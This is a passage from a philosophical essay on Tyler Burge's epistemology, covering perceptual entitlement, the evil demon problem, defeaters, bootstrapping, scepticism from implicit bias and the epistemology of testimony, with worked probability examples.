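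These verdicts could change over time. Burge also counts the conditions that sustain a perception's content as normal conditions, and he says that long association with a new environment can change that content. So if the sea creature's descendants stayed on land, they would eventually become entitled to their beliefs about bumps, and the descendants of people who settled on the sea floor could lose their entitlement. Burge does not say how long either change would take.

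### Healthy eyes and unwarranted beliefs

The sea creature at home helps to answer an objection from Hamid Vahid. As Altschul, Brueckner and Buford report it in *Vahid, Burge, and Perceptual Entitlement* (2014), Vahid objects that a correct account of perceptual warrant must allow a properly functioning perceptual system to produce an unwarranted belief, and that Burge's account doesn't. They reply that many such beliefs are consistent with Burge's account.

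They seem to be right. The sea creature's belief that there is a bump is one such belief, and so is the rabbit's belief that it is in danger, if rabbits have beliefs. Burge himself says that nature almost certainly contains types of perception that are unreliable even in normal conditions. Something may also go wrong between seeing and believing, so that a man whose eyes work perfectly believes that a round tile is square. Vahid's charge would have had more force against Burge's position in the 1990s, when he held that a perceiver's perceptions must have a certain reliability in normal circumstances. That comes closer to saying that healthy perception always brings warrant.

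### How finely to describe the process

Suppose a woman looks at a cave wall by the light of a lantern on the floor, and a pale-topped patch looks to her like a bump. The process that produced her belief can be described as sight, as judging shape from shading, or as judging shape from shading with a lantern at her feet. Sight might be right 98 times in 100 and judging shape from shading 90 times, but judging it with a lantern at one's feet might almost never be right. Whether her belief came from a reliable process therefore seems to depend on which description one chooses. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

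Burge calls it a "pseudo-problem" in a footnote and does not discuss it further. He thinks that philosophers run into it because they don't pay enough attention to the psychological processes that actually explain how a belief arises. His suggestion disposes of two of the three descriptions. "Sight" is too broad, because the visual system works out depth from shading in one way and from the difference between the two eyes' views in another. The description with the lantern is too narrow, because the woman's visual system works no differently by lantern light. That leaves judging shape from shading. (Graham refers readers to a 2019 paper by Jack Lyons for the best reply to the problem.)

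Burge ties reliability to the content of a belief as well as to the process that produces it, so beliefs from the same process can differ in reliability. Suppose that light still comes from above nine times in ten, but only one patch in five is a bump. Of 1,000 patches, 200 are bumps and 800 are dents. Then 180 bumps and 80 dents look like bumps, so the belief that a patch is a bump is right 180 times in 260, or about 69 per cent of the time. The belief that a patch is a dent is right 720 times in 740, or about 97 per cent of the time. The process as a whole is still right nine times in ten. On Burge's account, a person whose vision developed in this environment might be entitled to believe that a patch is a dent but not that a patch is a bump.

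It is also unclear exactly which conditions count as normal. People have sat around fires for a very long time, but firelit evenings count only if they helped to shape or sustain human vision. Including them would slightly lower the success rate. This hardly matters for a perception that is right nearly all the time, but one with a middling record could pass or fail depending on whether the evenings are included. Psychology can identify the process, but whether the evenings count depends on Burge's notion of normal conditions, which isn't precise on this point.

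### The brain in a vat

Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* describes two women who can't tell their situations apart. Norma walks around a park and sees what is there. Vicki floats in a vat of nutrients while a computer stimulates her senses so that everything looks to her just as it does to Norma. Vicki's perceptual beliefs are massively false, but many philosophers feel that they are as justified as Norma's. If they are, justification doesn't seem to depend on reliability. The problem goes back to a 1983 paper by Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer.

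For Burge, Vicki's entitlement depends on her connection to the ordinary world. She keeps it if she grew up there and someone kidnapped her and put her in the vat last night. She can have it even if she has been in the vat since birth, as long as her visual system evolved in an ordinary environment or the scientists copied their stimuli from one. But if neither she nor the vat has ever had any connection, however indirect, with round or red things, her states don't represent roundness or redness, so she doesn't share Norma's beliefs. In the first two cases she has warrant without knowledge. Her competence is as good as Norma's, but being in the vat keeps her from knowing.

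Some other reliabilists deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified, though they usually grant that she is rational to hold them. Graham names Thomas Senor, Jack Lyons and Sanford Goldberg, though Goldberg has since changed his mind. Alvin Goldman at one time said that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is reliable in the actual world. Vicki's beliefs pass this test because sight is reliable in the actual world. But Goldman also described a possible world, which he credited to Cohen, where people detect "clairvoyance waves" as we detect light. Their clairvoyance gives them accurate beliefs about their surroundings, but it isn't a reliable process in our world, so Goldman's test wrongly implies that those beliefs are unjustified.

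Ernest Sosa's version lets each speaker judge by the standards of their own world. Graham objects that the clairvoyants would then speak truly when they called their beliefs justified, and we would speak truly when we denied it. Burge avoids both results because the clairvoyants' normal conditions are those in which their clairvoyance developed, and it is reliable in those conditions. This is probably the best argument for his choice of conditions.

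In *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?*, Graham agrees with Burge that Vicki has warrant but doubts that Burge has explained why. If warrant is a good route to truth, why should a process that leads to truth in the park give warrant in the vat, where it does not lead to truth? On Graham's reconstruction, Burge reasons that warrant is compatible with accidental error, and that total deception is only accidental error on a large scale.

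Graham imagines an opponent who accepts the rest of Burge's account but holds that warrant requires the believer to be in normal conditions. This opponent can say that warrant tolerates only the errors that occur in normal conditions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even when the eyes are healthy and the surroundings ordinary. Graham compares this to a can opener that sometimes fails even when nothing is wrong with it. The opponent can also distinguish being wrong occasionally from being wrong nearly always, even if nobody can draw an exact line between them.

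Graham's solution is to treat warrant as part of a good route to truth. The whole route consists of a normally functioning competence in normal conditions. Vicki's visual system may be in perfect working order even though her conditions aren't normal, just as a car on a mechanic's lift may run perfectly even though it can't go anywhere. Graham therefore distinguishes two grades of warrant. Norma and Vicki share the lower grade, which consists in normal functioning, provided that the process is reliable in normal conditions. Only Norma has the higher grade, which also requires normal conditions. By 2023 he distinguished at least five grades.

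One could object that being in normal conditions is also part of the route, and nobody thinks Norma has any warrant merely for being in a park. The best reply is probably that the believer contributes the functioning but not the conditions, which is close to what Burge says about competence. Also, once there are two grades, Graham's imagined opponent can agree that Vicki has the lower one and dispute only whether it should be called warrant.

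### Functions acquired through selection

Graham's own account uses functions to explain why working order matters. In *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012), he proposed that entitlement consists in the normal functioning of a process whose function is to form true beliefs reliably. A process has that function if it persists partly because it forms true beliefs reliably. Similarly, hearts persist because they pump blood, so pumping is their function and the noise they make is a side effect.

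In *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, Graham (2023) points out that functions set standards that a thing can meet or fail to meet. A diseased heart is still supposed to pump. A healthy heart removed from the chest during surgery might still beat as it should without moving any blood. Vicki's visual system is like that healthy heart. It works as it did when it gave her ancestors true beliefs, and this is the positive fact about Vicki that Graham could not find in Burge's explanation. *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* criticises Burge's, Goldman's and Sosa's answers and develops this kind of account further.

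Burge also gives belief a function, that of being true, but this function is not biological. He thinks we can know of it by reflection, without looking at evolution, and he says that nature did not select for accuracy as such. This need not conflict with Graham's view, which requires only that reliably forming true beliefs helps explain why a process persists. Burge himself says that accuracy contributed enough to fitness to become a feature of most perceptual systems.

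The two accounts therefore agree about most cases. On both, the rabbit lacks warrant for believing that it is in danger, since its perceptions of danger are mostly wrong and persist because they seldom miss a fox. The accounts would disagree about imaginary land animals to whom pale-topped patches look like bumps, if these perceptions were right nine times in ten but persisted only because they were quick, and their being right never helped any of the animals to survive. The animals would meet Burge's conditions for being entitled to believe that there is a bump, but not Graham's. Real cases like this are hard to think of, if only because seeing bumps correctly helps animals avoid tripping over them.

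A more familiar test is the Swampman thought experiment, in which lightning strikes a log in a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a living man. Swampman has no ancestors and no past, so neither natural selection nor a designer gave his eyes a function. Graham thinks Swampman could still have warranted beliefs, and even knowledge, so he concludes that functions must have other sources as well. An organ might, for example, get its function from helping to maintain the organism that maintains it, which Swampman's eyes could start to do at once.

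Swampman is a problem for Burge too, but the problem arises before the question of warrant. Burge's reasoning about brains in vats implies that someone with no causal connection to round or red things cannot have perceptions of roundness or redness. So when Swampman first looks at an apple, he doesn't yet have a perceptual belief about it that could be warranted or unwarranted.

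## Checking for reasons to doubt

Once her grandfather says that the fruit is wax, the child is no longer entitled to believe that there is an apple on the table. Burge therefore distinguishes prima facie entitlement, which is enough for a belief if nothing counts against it, from all-things-considered entitlement, which is still enough after one has weighed any reasons for doubt.

### Evidence against the belief and evidence against its source

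In *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, Altschul (2012) distinguishes two ways of defeating an entitlement. An overriding defeater is evidence that the belief is false. Someone who has been reliably told that the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal isn't entitled to believe that one is longer, even though it looks longer. An undermining defeater is evidence that the source of the belief can't be trusted on this occasion. In Altschul's example, Peterson believes that it is completely dark around her. If she learns that an accident has just severed her optic nerve, she loses her entitlement, even though she has learned nothing about whether the lights are on.

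Reasons that override a belief and reasons that undermine it call for different responses. The child should now believe that the fruit is wax, but Peterson should have no view about the light. The station sign that points the other way overrides what the passer-by told the traveller, while the news that the passer-by arrived in town an hour ago would undermine it.

A room with 20 walls, counting partitions, makes the difference easier to measure. Ten walls are red, ten are white, and hidden lamps make all of them look red. A visitor who knows nothing of this looks at a wall and believes that it is red. She is entitled to her belief even if the wall is white. Then an attendant tells her about the walls and the lamps. Every wall looks red and half of them are, so

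P(red | looks red) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = ½.

The probability of ½ depends only on the number of red walls. If 15 of the 20 had been red, it would have been ¾, and she could have worked that out without looking. The wall's appearance is therefore no longer evidence of its colour. She should stop believing that the wall is red, but she has no grounds for believing that it is white. Undermining can also be partial. If the attendant had said that the lamps lit only five of the white walls, 15 walls would look red and ten of them would be red, so the probability would be ⅔.

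An overriding defeater leaves a wall's appearance as evidence of its colour, but must outweigh that evidence. Suppose a similar place has no lamps and 1,000 walls, half red and half white, and visitors see the colours correctly 98 times in 100. The decorator remembers what he painted and is right 90 times in 100, and his mistakes are independent of theirs. A wall looks red to a visitor, but the decorator says that it is white. This would happen with 49 red walls and nine white ones, so the probability that the wall is red is still about 84 per cent, and she should keep her belief but hold it less firmly. If the decorator were right 99 times in 100, the probability would drop to about 33 per cent, and she should give up her belief.

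### Responding to doubts without ruling them out first

Burge derives the duty to respond from the functions of belief, which include having some epistemic support and being as firm as that support allows. He adds that more is required of people who can do more. A small child only has to take in what her grandfather says, whereas an adult's belief is deficient if he could consider whether it is well founded, and doing so would affect its warrant, but he doesn't.

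But the visitor didn't have to check for lamps before she believed her eyes. Burge holds that only a threat with some warrant of its own can defeat an entitlement, and the mere possibility of lamps has none. He points out that small children know the colours of things before they know what an illusion is, and that adults, including scientists, ignore merely possible illusions. Other philosophers, including Crispin Wright and Stewart Cohen, disagree. They think that perception can warrant a belief only if one already has some warrant for relying on perception.

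Burge applies the same rule to the suggestion that we might be living in a computer simulation. A person who sees a ball may reason, as G. E. Moore did about his hands, that there is a ball here and that she is therefore not in a simulation without balls. Critics say this makes knowledge too easy. Burge agrees that her reasoning wouldn't answer someone who doubted there was a ball, but he thinks she doesn't owe the doubter an answer until the doubter has a reason for the doubt.

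He contrasts this with a story by Thompson Clarke about plane spotters who can't tell a common type of aircraft from a rare one. The spotters don't know what they are looking at, and here the threat is real because their superiors know that the rare type exists. The spotters themselves have never heard of it.

### Doubts one has and doubts one should have had

So an evaluator has to decide whose information counts, and what state it has to be in. James Pryor, as Burge reads him, lets any contrary belief count, even an irrational one. Imagine a small boy who has had a nightmare and believes that a witch has turned everything red in the house white. He looks at an apple and, in spite of the witch, believes that it is red. On Pryor's view he isn't warranted in believing this. Burge replies that a belief without warrant has nothing to set against the boy's eyesight. The boy is incoherent, and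 perhaps he doesn't know that the apple is red while he also believes in the witch's work, but the fault lies in what he believes about the witch. (The same disagreement comes up when a hearer doubts a speaker out of prejudice.)

On Burge's own test, accessible information against a belief counts even if the believer hasn't drawn the conclusion. Suppose a notice about the lamps hangs by the door of the red room. A man who reads it but doesn't connect it with the walls he sees has a defeater, even though he has no doubts. A man who walks past without reading it probably has none, since Burge says that people have only reasons that are in their minds or easy to infer from what is there. A test that considered only people's beliefs would find no defeater in either case, which seems too lenient toward the man who read the notice.

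Some philosophers think this test is too lenient on the man who didn't read the notice. In *Should have known*, Goldberg (2017) argues that a person should have known something they don't know when someone else has, or would have, a legitimate expectation that requires them to know it, even if their evidence put them in no position to know. If the man is a surveyor paid to record the colours of the walls, his client can legitimately expect him to read notices, but nobody can if he is crossing the room to get to the café. A four-year-old who can't read keeps her entitlement on all of these tests. *Normative expectations in epistemology* (Goldberg 2021) lists many other kinds of expectation, including those of institutions, morality and friends.

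The claim that the surveyor's ignorance cancels his warrant goes a step further. Philosophers call this normative defeat. In *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, Goldberg warns against basing the claim on some well-known thought experiments by Gilbert Harman, in which evidence that a person doesn't have deprives them of knowledge but, Harman thought, not of justification. The plane spotters fit this description, and the surveyor may too. One can say that he was careless and doesn't know the colour of the wall without finding fault with how he formed his belief. *Against normative defeat* (2021) makes a general case against normative defeat, and *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* defends the view that only the evidence a person has matters, even for irresponsible inquirers.

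An isolated community is the hardest case for these tests. Suppose everyone in a remote valley has learned from their elders that left-handed people steal, and the evidence against this is in court records on the other side of the mountains. The villagers have no doubts about the belief and cannot get to the records. Whether they should have known depends on whose expectations are legitimate. If the villagers' own customs settle that, and the custom is never to ask outsiders, then no villager has failed to meet a legitimate expectation. *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* objects to Goldberg that bad social norms can in this way affect what counts as a good belief. The chapter argues that appealing to moral duties instead of social ones does no better, partly because moral blame itself depends on what a person could have known.

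Burge's account allows a simpler criticism of the villagers. If the elders were never a reliable source on left-handed people, the villagers had no warrant in the first place.

### A source that certifies itself

Before she hears about the lamps, the visitor to the red room wonders whether her colour vision is reliable. She looks at a wall, notes that it looks red to her and that it is red, and concludes that her vision got it right. She does the same with the other 19 walls, counts 20 correct out of 20, and decides that her colour vision is reliable, although it was right about only ten of the walls.

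Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Altschul credits Richard Fumerton, Jonathan Vogel and Stewart Cohen with turning it into an objection to any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know it is reliable. Burge's theory is of this kind. If the visitor is entitled to believe that each wall is red, and can tell how each one looks to her, the rest seems to follow by ordinary reasoning.

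One could block her reasoning by requiring that she already have grounds for trusting her eyes, but then small children would know nothing by sight. James Van Cleve and Michael Bergmann accept the reasoning. Bergmann thinks it looks bad only because it couldn't persuade anyone who doubted the source. Altschul rejects both answers and bases another on the distinction between entitlement and justification. He sets a higher standard for justification than Burge does, requiring a justified person to be able and willing to examine her own reasons. The visitor is entitled to believe that the wall is red without examining hers. But "My vision got this one right" is a conclusion about her own experience, and it needs a justification. If she examined her reasons, she would see that she was relying on her vision to confirm that her vision was right. So her warrant doesn't carry over to that conclusion,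 although it would carry over to one about the world, such as that someone had painted the wall.

Altschul wants to keep the principle that whoever is warranted in a belief is also warranted in what she knowingly deduces from it. He therefore concludes that the visitor now has a reason to doubt that the wall is red, and has lost her entitlement to believe it. A four-year-old beside her who has never thought about her own eyesight keeps her entitlement. Altschul accepts this drawback and suggests that the adult may regain her entitlement when she stops the exercise, or may ask the child what colour the wall is.

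Burge's answer gives up less, because he says that the mistake is in the last step, from the run of successes to reliability, and has nothing to do with entitlement. Someone could check their beliefs about geography in the same way, reasoning that they believe Istanbul is more populous than Vienna, and it is, so they got that right. These beliefs may rest on excellent reasons, such as a census, but the list would still be no evidence that the person is good at geography, because it compares each belief with itself. A real test needs independent checks, such as taking a flake of paint out into the daylight. On this view, the visitor can go on believing her eyes while she wonders whether they are reliable, which seems right.

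Burge does allow a shorter argument for reliability. Someone who is warranted in believing that an apple is red, and warranted in thinking that she has this warrant, may conclude that a reliable process produced the belief, since warrant requires one. Many will find this almost as suspicious as bootstrapping. Burge concedes that the reasoning provides no evidence and resolves no doubts, and that a person with bad eyes could go through it without noticing that it fails for them.

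If the man on the train assumes that every stranger who has struck him as threatening was in fact threatening, he will find no mistakes in his record of these judgments.

### Saul's argument from implicit bias

Jennifer Saul thinks that nearly everyone has grounds for doubt about judgements like his. *Scepticism and Implicit Bias* (Saul 2018), which dates from 2013, starts from psychologists' work on implicit biases, which are largely unconscious and automatic tendencies to associate traits with social groups. *Cognitive bias, scepticism and understanding* (Carter and Pritchard 2017) describes evidence that people rate the same CV higher when the name on it is typically white rather than black, or male rather than female. *Implicit bias and prejudice* describes another experiment, in which participants choosing a police chief tended to think it important to be streetwise when a man had that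 quality, but not when a woman did.

Saul argues that people therefore have good reason to think they make systematic errors whenever they recognise the social group of the person whose claim, argument or question they are considering. They can't tell which of their judgements are affected, and their earlier judgements about whom to believe have also shaped the rest of their beliefs. She contrasts this doubt with the traditional sceptic's, which gives no reason to think anyone is actually deceived. Carter and Pritchard find the contrast odd, since the traditional sceptic never claimed to have such a reason. But such a reason is what matters by Burge's standard, and Saul's evidence is a warranted threat, like the attendant's remark about the lamps.

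Director, in *A Dilemma for Saulish Skepticism*, replies that Saul's argument either defeats itself or isn't sceptical. If people can't trust their faculties, they can't trust the perception and testimony through which psychologists gathered the evidence and Saul learned of it. If the argument is weak enough to avoid this problem, it no longer supports scepticism. The charge works against Saul's most sweeping statements, such as that we "really should not trust ourselves as inquirers", but it is much less effective against a limited doubt about our judgements of other people, because comparing the average marks that two groups of readers gave the same CV doesn't require anyone to judge the applicant. Carter and Pritchard also read Saul's scepticism as local, though wide enough to be disturbing.

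Director also argues that the doubt must spread. If many of my beliefs are biased and I don't know which, I should distrust them all. But as the red room shows, how much I should distrust them depends on the rate of error. Suppose a manager reads 100 CVs, 50 from men and 50 from women, half of each group strong, and his only mistake is to mark down ten of the 25 strong women. He is right 90 times in 100, and if that is all he learns, he can still be fairly confident of each judgement. If he also learns that his mistakes are all among the 35 women he called weak, he should doubt those judgements more, since only 25 of them (71 per cent) are right, and he has no reason to doubt the rest, including his 15 judgements that a woman is strong. Experiments with CVs show that there is a bias, but the size of the doubt depends on how many individual judgements the bias reverses, which a difference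 in average marks doesn't by itself reveal.

Learning that one is biased does not by itself defeat a belief either. People who learn that their vision assumes light from above have no reason to stop believing that the bumps they see are real, and Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, defends a constructive role for bias in human life. So Saul needs evidence of error, not only of bias. Critics have questioned the data on implicit bias, and Holroyd and Saul (2018), in *Implicit bias and reform efforts in philosophy*, answer two of their concerns. A person who knows of both the findings and the criticism has a weaker defeater than one who knows only the findings.

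*Implicit bias and prejudice* offers another reply, that people may be able to notice their biases at work. In some experiments, participants became aware that their behaviour was biased. If people could do this reliably, they would know which judgements to doubt, but it is unclear how well they can do it outside the laboratory.

Saul's argument affects people differently depending on what they know and how reliable their judgement was to begin with. If the man's association between looks and danger is unreliable, he was never entitled to his belief, and the research only gives him a way to find that out. A careful interviewer whose judgements are reliable is entitled to them, but she may lose that entitlement by reading the research. An equally reliable colleague who has never heard of the research keeps his entitlement, unless one accepts normative defeat and thinks that people who hire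 others ought to know about it.

Saul doubts that people can correct the judgements they have already made, and puts her hope in preventing new errors and, eventually, in a society without the stereotypes. But whether or not interventions against bias work, a person can sometimes test a single suspect judgement. Rettler and Rettler argue in *Epistemic Duty and Implicit Bias* that people have an epistemic duty to get rid of harmful implicit biases. They describe an imaginary philosophy professor, Gina, who is sure that the women in her class talk about their feelings more than the men do. A colleague who sits in notices that she corrects a woman for saying "I feel that", but not a man who has just said the same. For the next few classes Gina pays attention to how each student begins, and finds that the men say "I feel that" just as often.

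## Judging beliefs taken from what others say

A passer-by tells a traveller that the station is the second street on the left. He has no grounds for doubting her and no particular grounds for trusting her. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether he needs grounds for trusting her. David Hume thought that a hearer needs evidence of the speaker's trustworthiness. Thomas Reid thought, as Burge does, that people may take each other at their word until they have a reason not to.

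### The Acceptance Principle

Majors quotes the 1993 wording of Burge's Acceptance Principle. Under this principle, if someone presents something to you as true and you find it intelligible, you are entitled to accept it unless you have stronger reasons not to.

Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, notes that Burge counts obvious presuppositions, as well as statements, among the things a speaker presents as true. Someone who asks when the bakery closed down therefore presents it as true that the bakery closed down. Burge leaves out what a speaker only hints at. If you ask whether a restaurant is good and hear that the chairs are comfortable, his principle doesn't entitle you to believe that the food is bad.

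The hearer may also have misunderstood. Suppose the passer-by said "seventh" and the traveller heard "second". Graham reformulates the principle so that the traveller is still entitled to believe it's the second street, just as someone who sees an illusion can be entitled to believe that things are as they look. Burge accepts this wider version. Malmgren (2013), in *A Priori Testimony Revisited*, points out that on Burge's account even a vivid hallucination of someone speaking can give a person warrant.

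This is only a starting point. Burge himself wondered, "with some hyperbole", whether the principle is ever the last word for "anyone over the age of eleven". If the passer-by giggles, for example, the traveller has to weigh that too.

A hearer can also be entitled to a belief without knowing it to be true. Suppose the man on the train comes home and tells his wife that a threatening stranger got on. If he got the belief from an unreliable association, it has no warrant. But his wife understands him and so far has no reason to doubt him, so she is entitled to the belief although he isn't. She doesn't know it, though, even if it happens to be true. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains that for Burge a hearer's knowledge depends on both the hearer's own entitlement and warrants further back in the chain of speakers, and here the earlier warrants are missing.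 When she asks what the stranger did and her husband can't name anything, she also gains a reason for doubt.

On this account, testimony gives the hearer a new warrant and also passes on whatever warrant the speaker had, much as memory preserves a belief's warrant over time. Casullo's *Testimony and A Priori Knowledge* (2007) rejects the comparison with memory. Graham reports that Casullo thinks testimony only creates warrant, while Goldberg thinks it only passes warrant on. If Goldberg is right, the wife has no warrant from her husband's word even before she asks her question.

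### Hume's demand for independent reasons

Philosophers who follow Hume are called reductionists because they want to reduce the warrant for believing others to warrant from other sources. *It Takes Two to Tango*, by Jennifer Lackey, lists these sources as sense perception, memory and inductive inference. A reductionist can accept that the traveller has warrant for believing the passer-by. The traveller has seen that people who give directions usually have no motive to mislead, and that people carrying shopping bags usually live nearby, so he can infer that the passer-by is probably right.

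Burge can accept that the traveller could reason like this, and that his belief would then be justified as well. The dispute is about whether the belief would be warranted without the reasoning, and about where the reasons come from. Most people have checked only a tiny fraction of what others have told them, and they also learned much of what they know about who is trustworthy from others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists this "insufficient inductive base" among the main arguments against requiring hearers to have reasons. In favor of requiring them, it lists speakers' ability to deceive and the worry that a hearer who asks for no reasons is gullible.

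Young children provide the strongest support for Reid's view. He argued that if trust came from reasoning and experience, it would increase with age, but it is strongest in childhood, and experience then limits it. A child who waited for evidence that her parents were reliable would never learn enough language to understand the evidence. Burge points out that children, and often adults, have no reasons against accepting what they hear, and holds that they can learn from it without using the principle as a premise.

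Jaswal and colleagues (2010), in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, tested how far this trust goes. An experimenter misled three-year-olds about where she had hidden a sticker. She told some children the wrong place, and for others she marked the wrong place with an arrow. All of them were fooled at first. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the other place, but those who heard her say it went on believing her, so their trust did not rest on a record of her past successes.

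That experiment also supports an objection to the argument from children. In *Testimony and the Infant/Child Objection* (2005), Lackey argues that if small children can't have reasons to trust someone, they probably can't appreciate reasons to distrust someone either. Burge's principle has an exception for stronger reasons, so children would be a problem for his view too. I think Burge has a partial answer. A person who can't have counter-reasons still has none, so the exception doesn't apply to her, whereas a person who can't have supporting reasons fails a test that requires them. But it is odd that a child could keep her entitlement through any number of false statements just because she can't learn from them.

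A reductionist can also say that children don't know what they learn this way, or that the rules are different for adults. Graham says most critics grant the point about children and then stress how much adults know about the reliability of testimony. But then the nature of learning from others would have to change as people grow up, and it is hard to say when a child who knows from her mother that whales are mammals would start to need evidence about her mother.

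### From an intelligible message to a true one

Reid explained people's trust in each other as a gift of nature. Burge wanted to show that it also has a basis in reason itself. His argument goes like this:

1. If a message is intelligible, that is a sign that it comes from a rational source.
2. If a source is rational, that is a sign that what it presents as true is true.
3. So if a message is intelligible, that is a sign that it is true, and a hearer may accept it unless there are stronger reasons not to.

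The word "sign" leaves room for exceptions. Burge holds that the connections are a priori, meaning that we can know them without relying on the senses, so he isn't reporting that most people have turned out to be honest. Graham accepts Burge's principle but rejects his argument for it. He compares this to agreeing with Kant that killing is wrong while rejecting Kant's derivation of that claim.

**From intelligibility to rationality.** A speaker needs beliefs and intentions to state something, and Burge thinks only a being who reasons, more or less well, can have ones complex enough for that. Graham thinks it is no objection to Burge that a parrot can produce an intelligible sentence, or that the tide could leave pebbles in the shape of one, because Burge claims only that intelligible messages come from rational sources in normal conditions.

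**From rationality to competence.** A rational being relies on perception, memory and reasoning, and corrects its mistakes. Burge infers that its beliefs are mostly true in normal conditions. But much of what people tell each other is what they have seen, and Burge no longer thinks that perception has to be reliable, even in normal conditions. Graham asks how, in that case, the reliability of testimony could follow from the nature of reason. Memory gives you true beliefs later only if you put true beliefs in. Similarly, even a perfect channel between two minds would carry only as much truth as the speaker had. Burge calls it a "complex and deep issue" whether a rational being's use of perception is reliable enough, and he leaves this part of the argument most open.

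A rational person can have excellent reasons to lie, and Graham admits that for a long time he could not see why we should expect rational beings to say what they believe. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present truth regardless of anyone's special interests. Someone who lies for a good reason may be rational all things considered, but the lie sets one function of reason against another. Unless the hearer has some sign of special interests, he may presume that the speaker's reason is working as a whole.

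Burge supports this with three observations, which Graham illustrates. Two scientists competing for a prize have the same reason to believe what the experiment shows, whichever of them it favours. A wife who deceives herself about her husband's affair is irrational, even if the self-deception saves her marriage. Someone who remembers a debt is entitled to rely on that memory, even though he would be excused from paying if he had forgotten.

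Graham accepts all three but thinks they show only that reason has the function of giving the truth to the person who has it, whether or not she likes it. It doesn't follow that reason has the function of giving the truth to other people. People don't believe things at will, but assertion is an action, and an action can be perfectly rational when one practical reason outweighs another. Graham borrows an example from David Owens of a woman who takes a nap instead of a walk because she would rather rest than get some fresh air. Her reason is working properly. Now suppose the passer-by sends the traveller the wrong way because she thinks he is following a friend of hers. She has weighed her reasons and hasn't deceived herself about anything, so it is hard to see what part of her reason is failing. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the derivation.

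Graham also objects that something can have a function without performing it reliably. Markings can have the function of hiding an animal even if predators find most of the animals that have them, provided the markings help often enough. So even if reason did have the function of presenting truth to others, it might not do so most of the time.

### A diary from another planet

Burge's argument applies to every rational source, and Graham notes that this includes Martians and intelligent blobs. Lackey tests this with a case in which Sam sees a being from another planet drop a book in a forest. The book seems to be a diary in English, and it says that tigers have eaten some of the explorers from the author's planet. Sam has no reason to distrust the book, but he knows nothing about these beings. For all he knows, they write diaries as jokes, or use English words to mean something else. Lackey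 thinks it would be irrational for him to believe what he reads. She concludes that hearers need some positive reasons, although she thinks the speaker's reliability matters too. Perrine's *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* argues that the counterexample fails.

If Burge's derivation works, Sam is entitled to believe the diary, at least until he finds a reason against it. Many people will think that this counts against the derivation. Graham's version of the principle can handle the diary better. He agrees with Burge that believing others is reliable in normal conditions, but he has defended the principle on empirical grounds. Assertion and understanding depend on each other, because speakers can achieve very little by asserting things if hearers have stopped getting anything useful from assertions. This limits how far speakers can depart from the truth. The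 normal conditions for understanding speech are those in which human beings evolved language and each of us learned our own. Sam knows that an alien diary comes from outside those conditions, which plausibly gives him a reason to doubt that his habit of taking people at their word will be reliable here. So one can agree with Lackey about Sam without requiring the traveller to have reasons.

Resting the principle on facts about human social life makes it more vulnerable, because it could then turn out to be false, or true only of some kinds of talk. Burge wanted to avoid this risk.

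### What Burge withdrew

In 1993 Burge also claimed that people are sometimes warranted a priori in accepting a particular statement. This is stronger than claiming that the principle has an a priori basis, because hearers normally have to hear or read a statement before they can believe it. He restricted the claim to statements that one can understand without looking around, such as "Zebras are larger than red poppies". "That is brand new" doesn't qualify, because one has to see what the speaker is pointing at. The passer-by's directions don't qualify either, because which street is the second on the left depends on where the traveller is standing.

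Graham illustrates the claim with examples. Sally has proved that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick, who believes her. On Burge's old view, Rick now knows this a priori, although he hasn't seen the proof. Steve tells Rachel that housecats are smaller than koalas. Rachel has an a priori warrant for believing it, but the knowledge she gains is empirical, because Steve learned it through his senses. Burge thought most people once knew Pythagoras's theorem in the way Rick knows about 65,537.

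Burge's main defence was that perception may trigger a warrant without contributing to it. A student may need a chalk diagram to follow a proof in geometry, but her warrant for believing the theorem comes from understanding the proof, not from seeing the diagram. Likewise, Burge said, we hear sounds, but our warrant comes from understanding what someone has asserted. He also imagined beings who could pass assertions into each other's minds without using the senses. They could learn from each other, so perhaps the senses are not essential to our warrant either.

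David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith replied to Burge in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*. According to Malmgren, one of their points is that a belief can depend on perception for its warrant even if the believer doesn't reason from what she perceives. For example, someone who looks at a clock believes that it's ten past four without reasoning about hands and dials, but nobody would say she knows the time a priori. Burge answered in *Interlocution, perception, and memory* (1997) and kept his view for the time being.

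Malmgren developed the objection with the case of a professor whose three-year-old daughter sees that the lights are on in his office and believes that he is there. She doesn't see him, and she may be unable to reproduce any reasoning from the lights to his being there. Seeing the lights still helps to warrant her belief. So, Malmgren argued, the gap between the words we hear and the content we understand doesn't show that hearing the words contributes nothing.

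She also asked what a hearer is supposed to be warranted a priori in believing. It can't be that Max has just said that Bettie likes chocolate cake, because knowing that requires seeing or hearing Max. Graham replies on Burge's behalf that understanding gives the hearer the belief that *someone* has said this, and perception adds that it was Max. Malmgren goes further in a 2013 paper, arguing that people believe what they hear partly because they believe that a certain person said it, and that this belief is itself a partial reason. That seems right about many conversations. It is also close to Casullo's charge that hearers have reasons after all, and like that charge, it depends on whether hearers actually reason from who said what.

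By 2011 Burge had changed his mind, and he published his new view in the 2013 volume. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that none of his critics had identified the problem that convinced him. He had concluded that a hearer's warrant doesn't depend on her hearing, because she can keep it when she mishears. He came to think that she keeps it only because her hearing is generally reliable. The comparison with geometry also fails on this view. A student who misreads the teacher's diagram but thinks of a good proof is warranted in believing the theorem she has proved. Rick, however, has to get right what Sally said, and for human beings, being good at that includes perceiving words well. Beings with direct access to each other's minds might have a priori warrants for beliefs taken from what others say, but humans don't.

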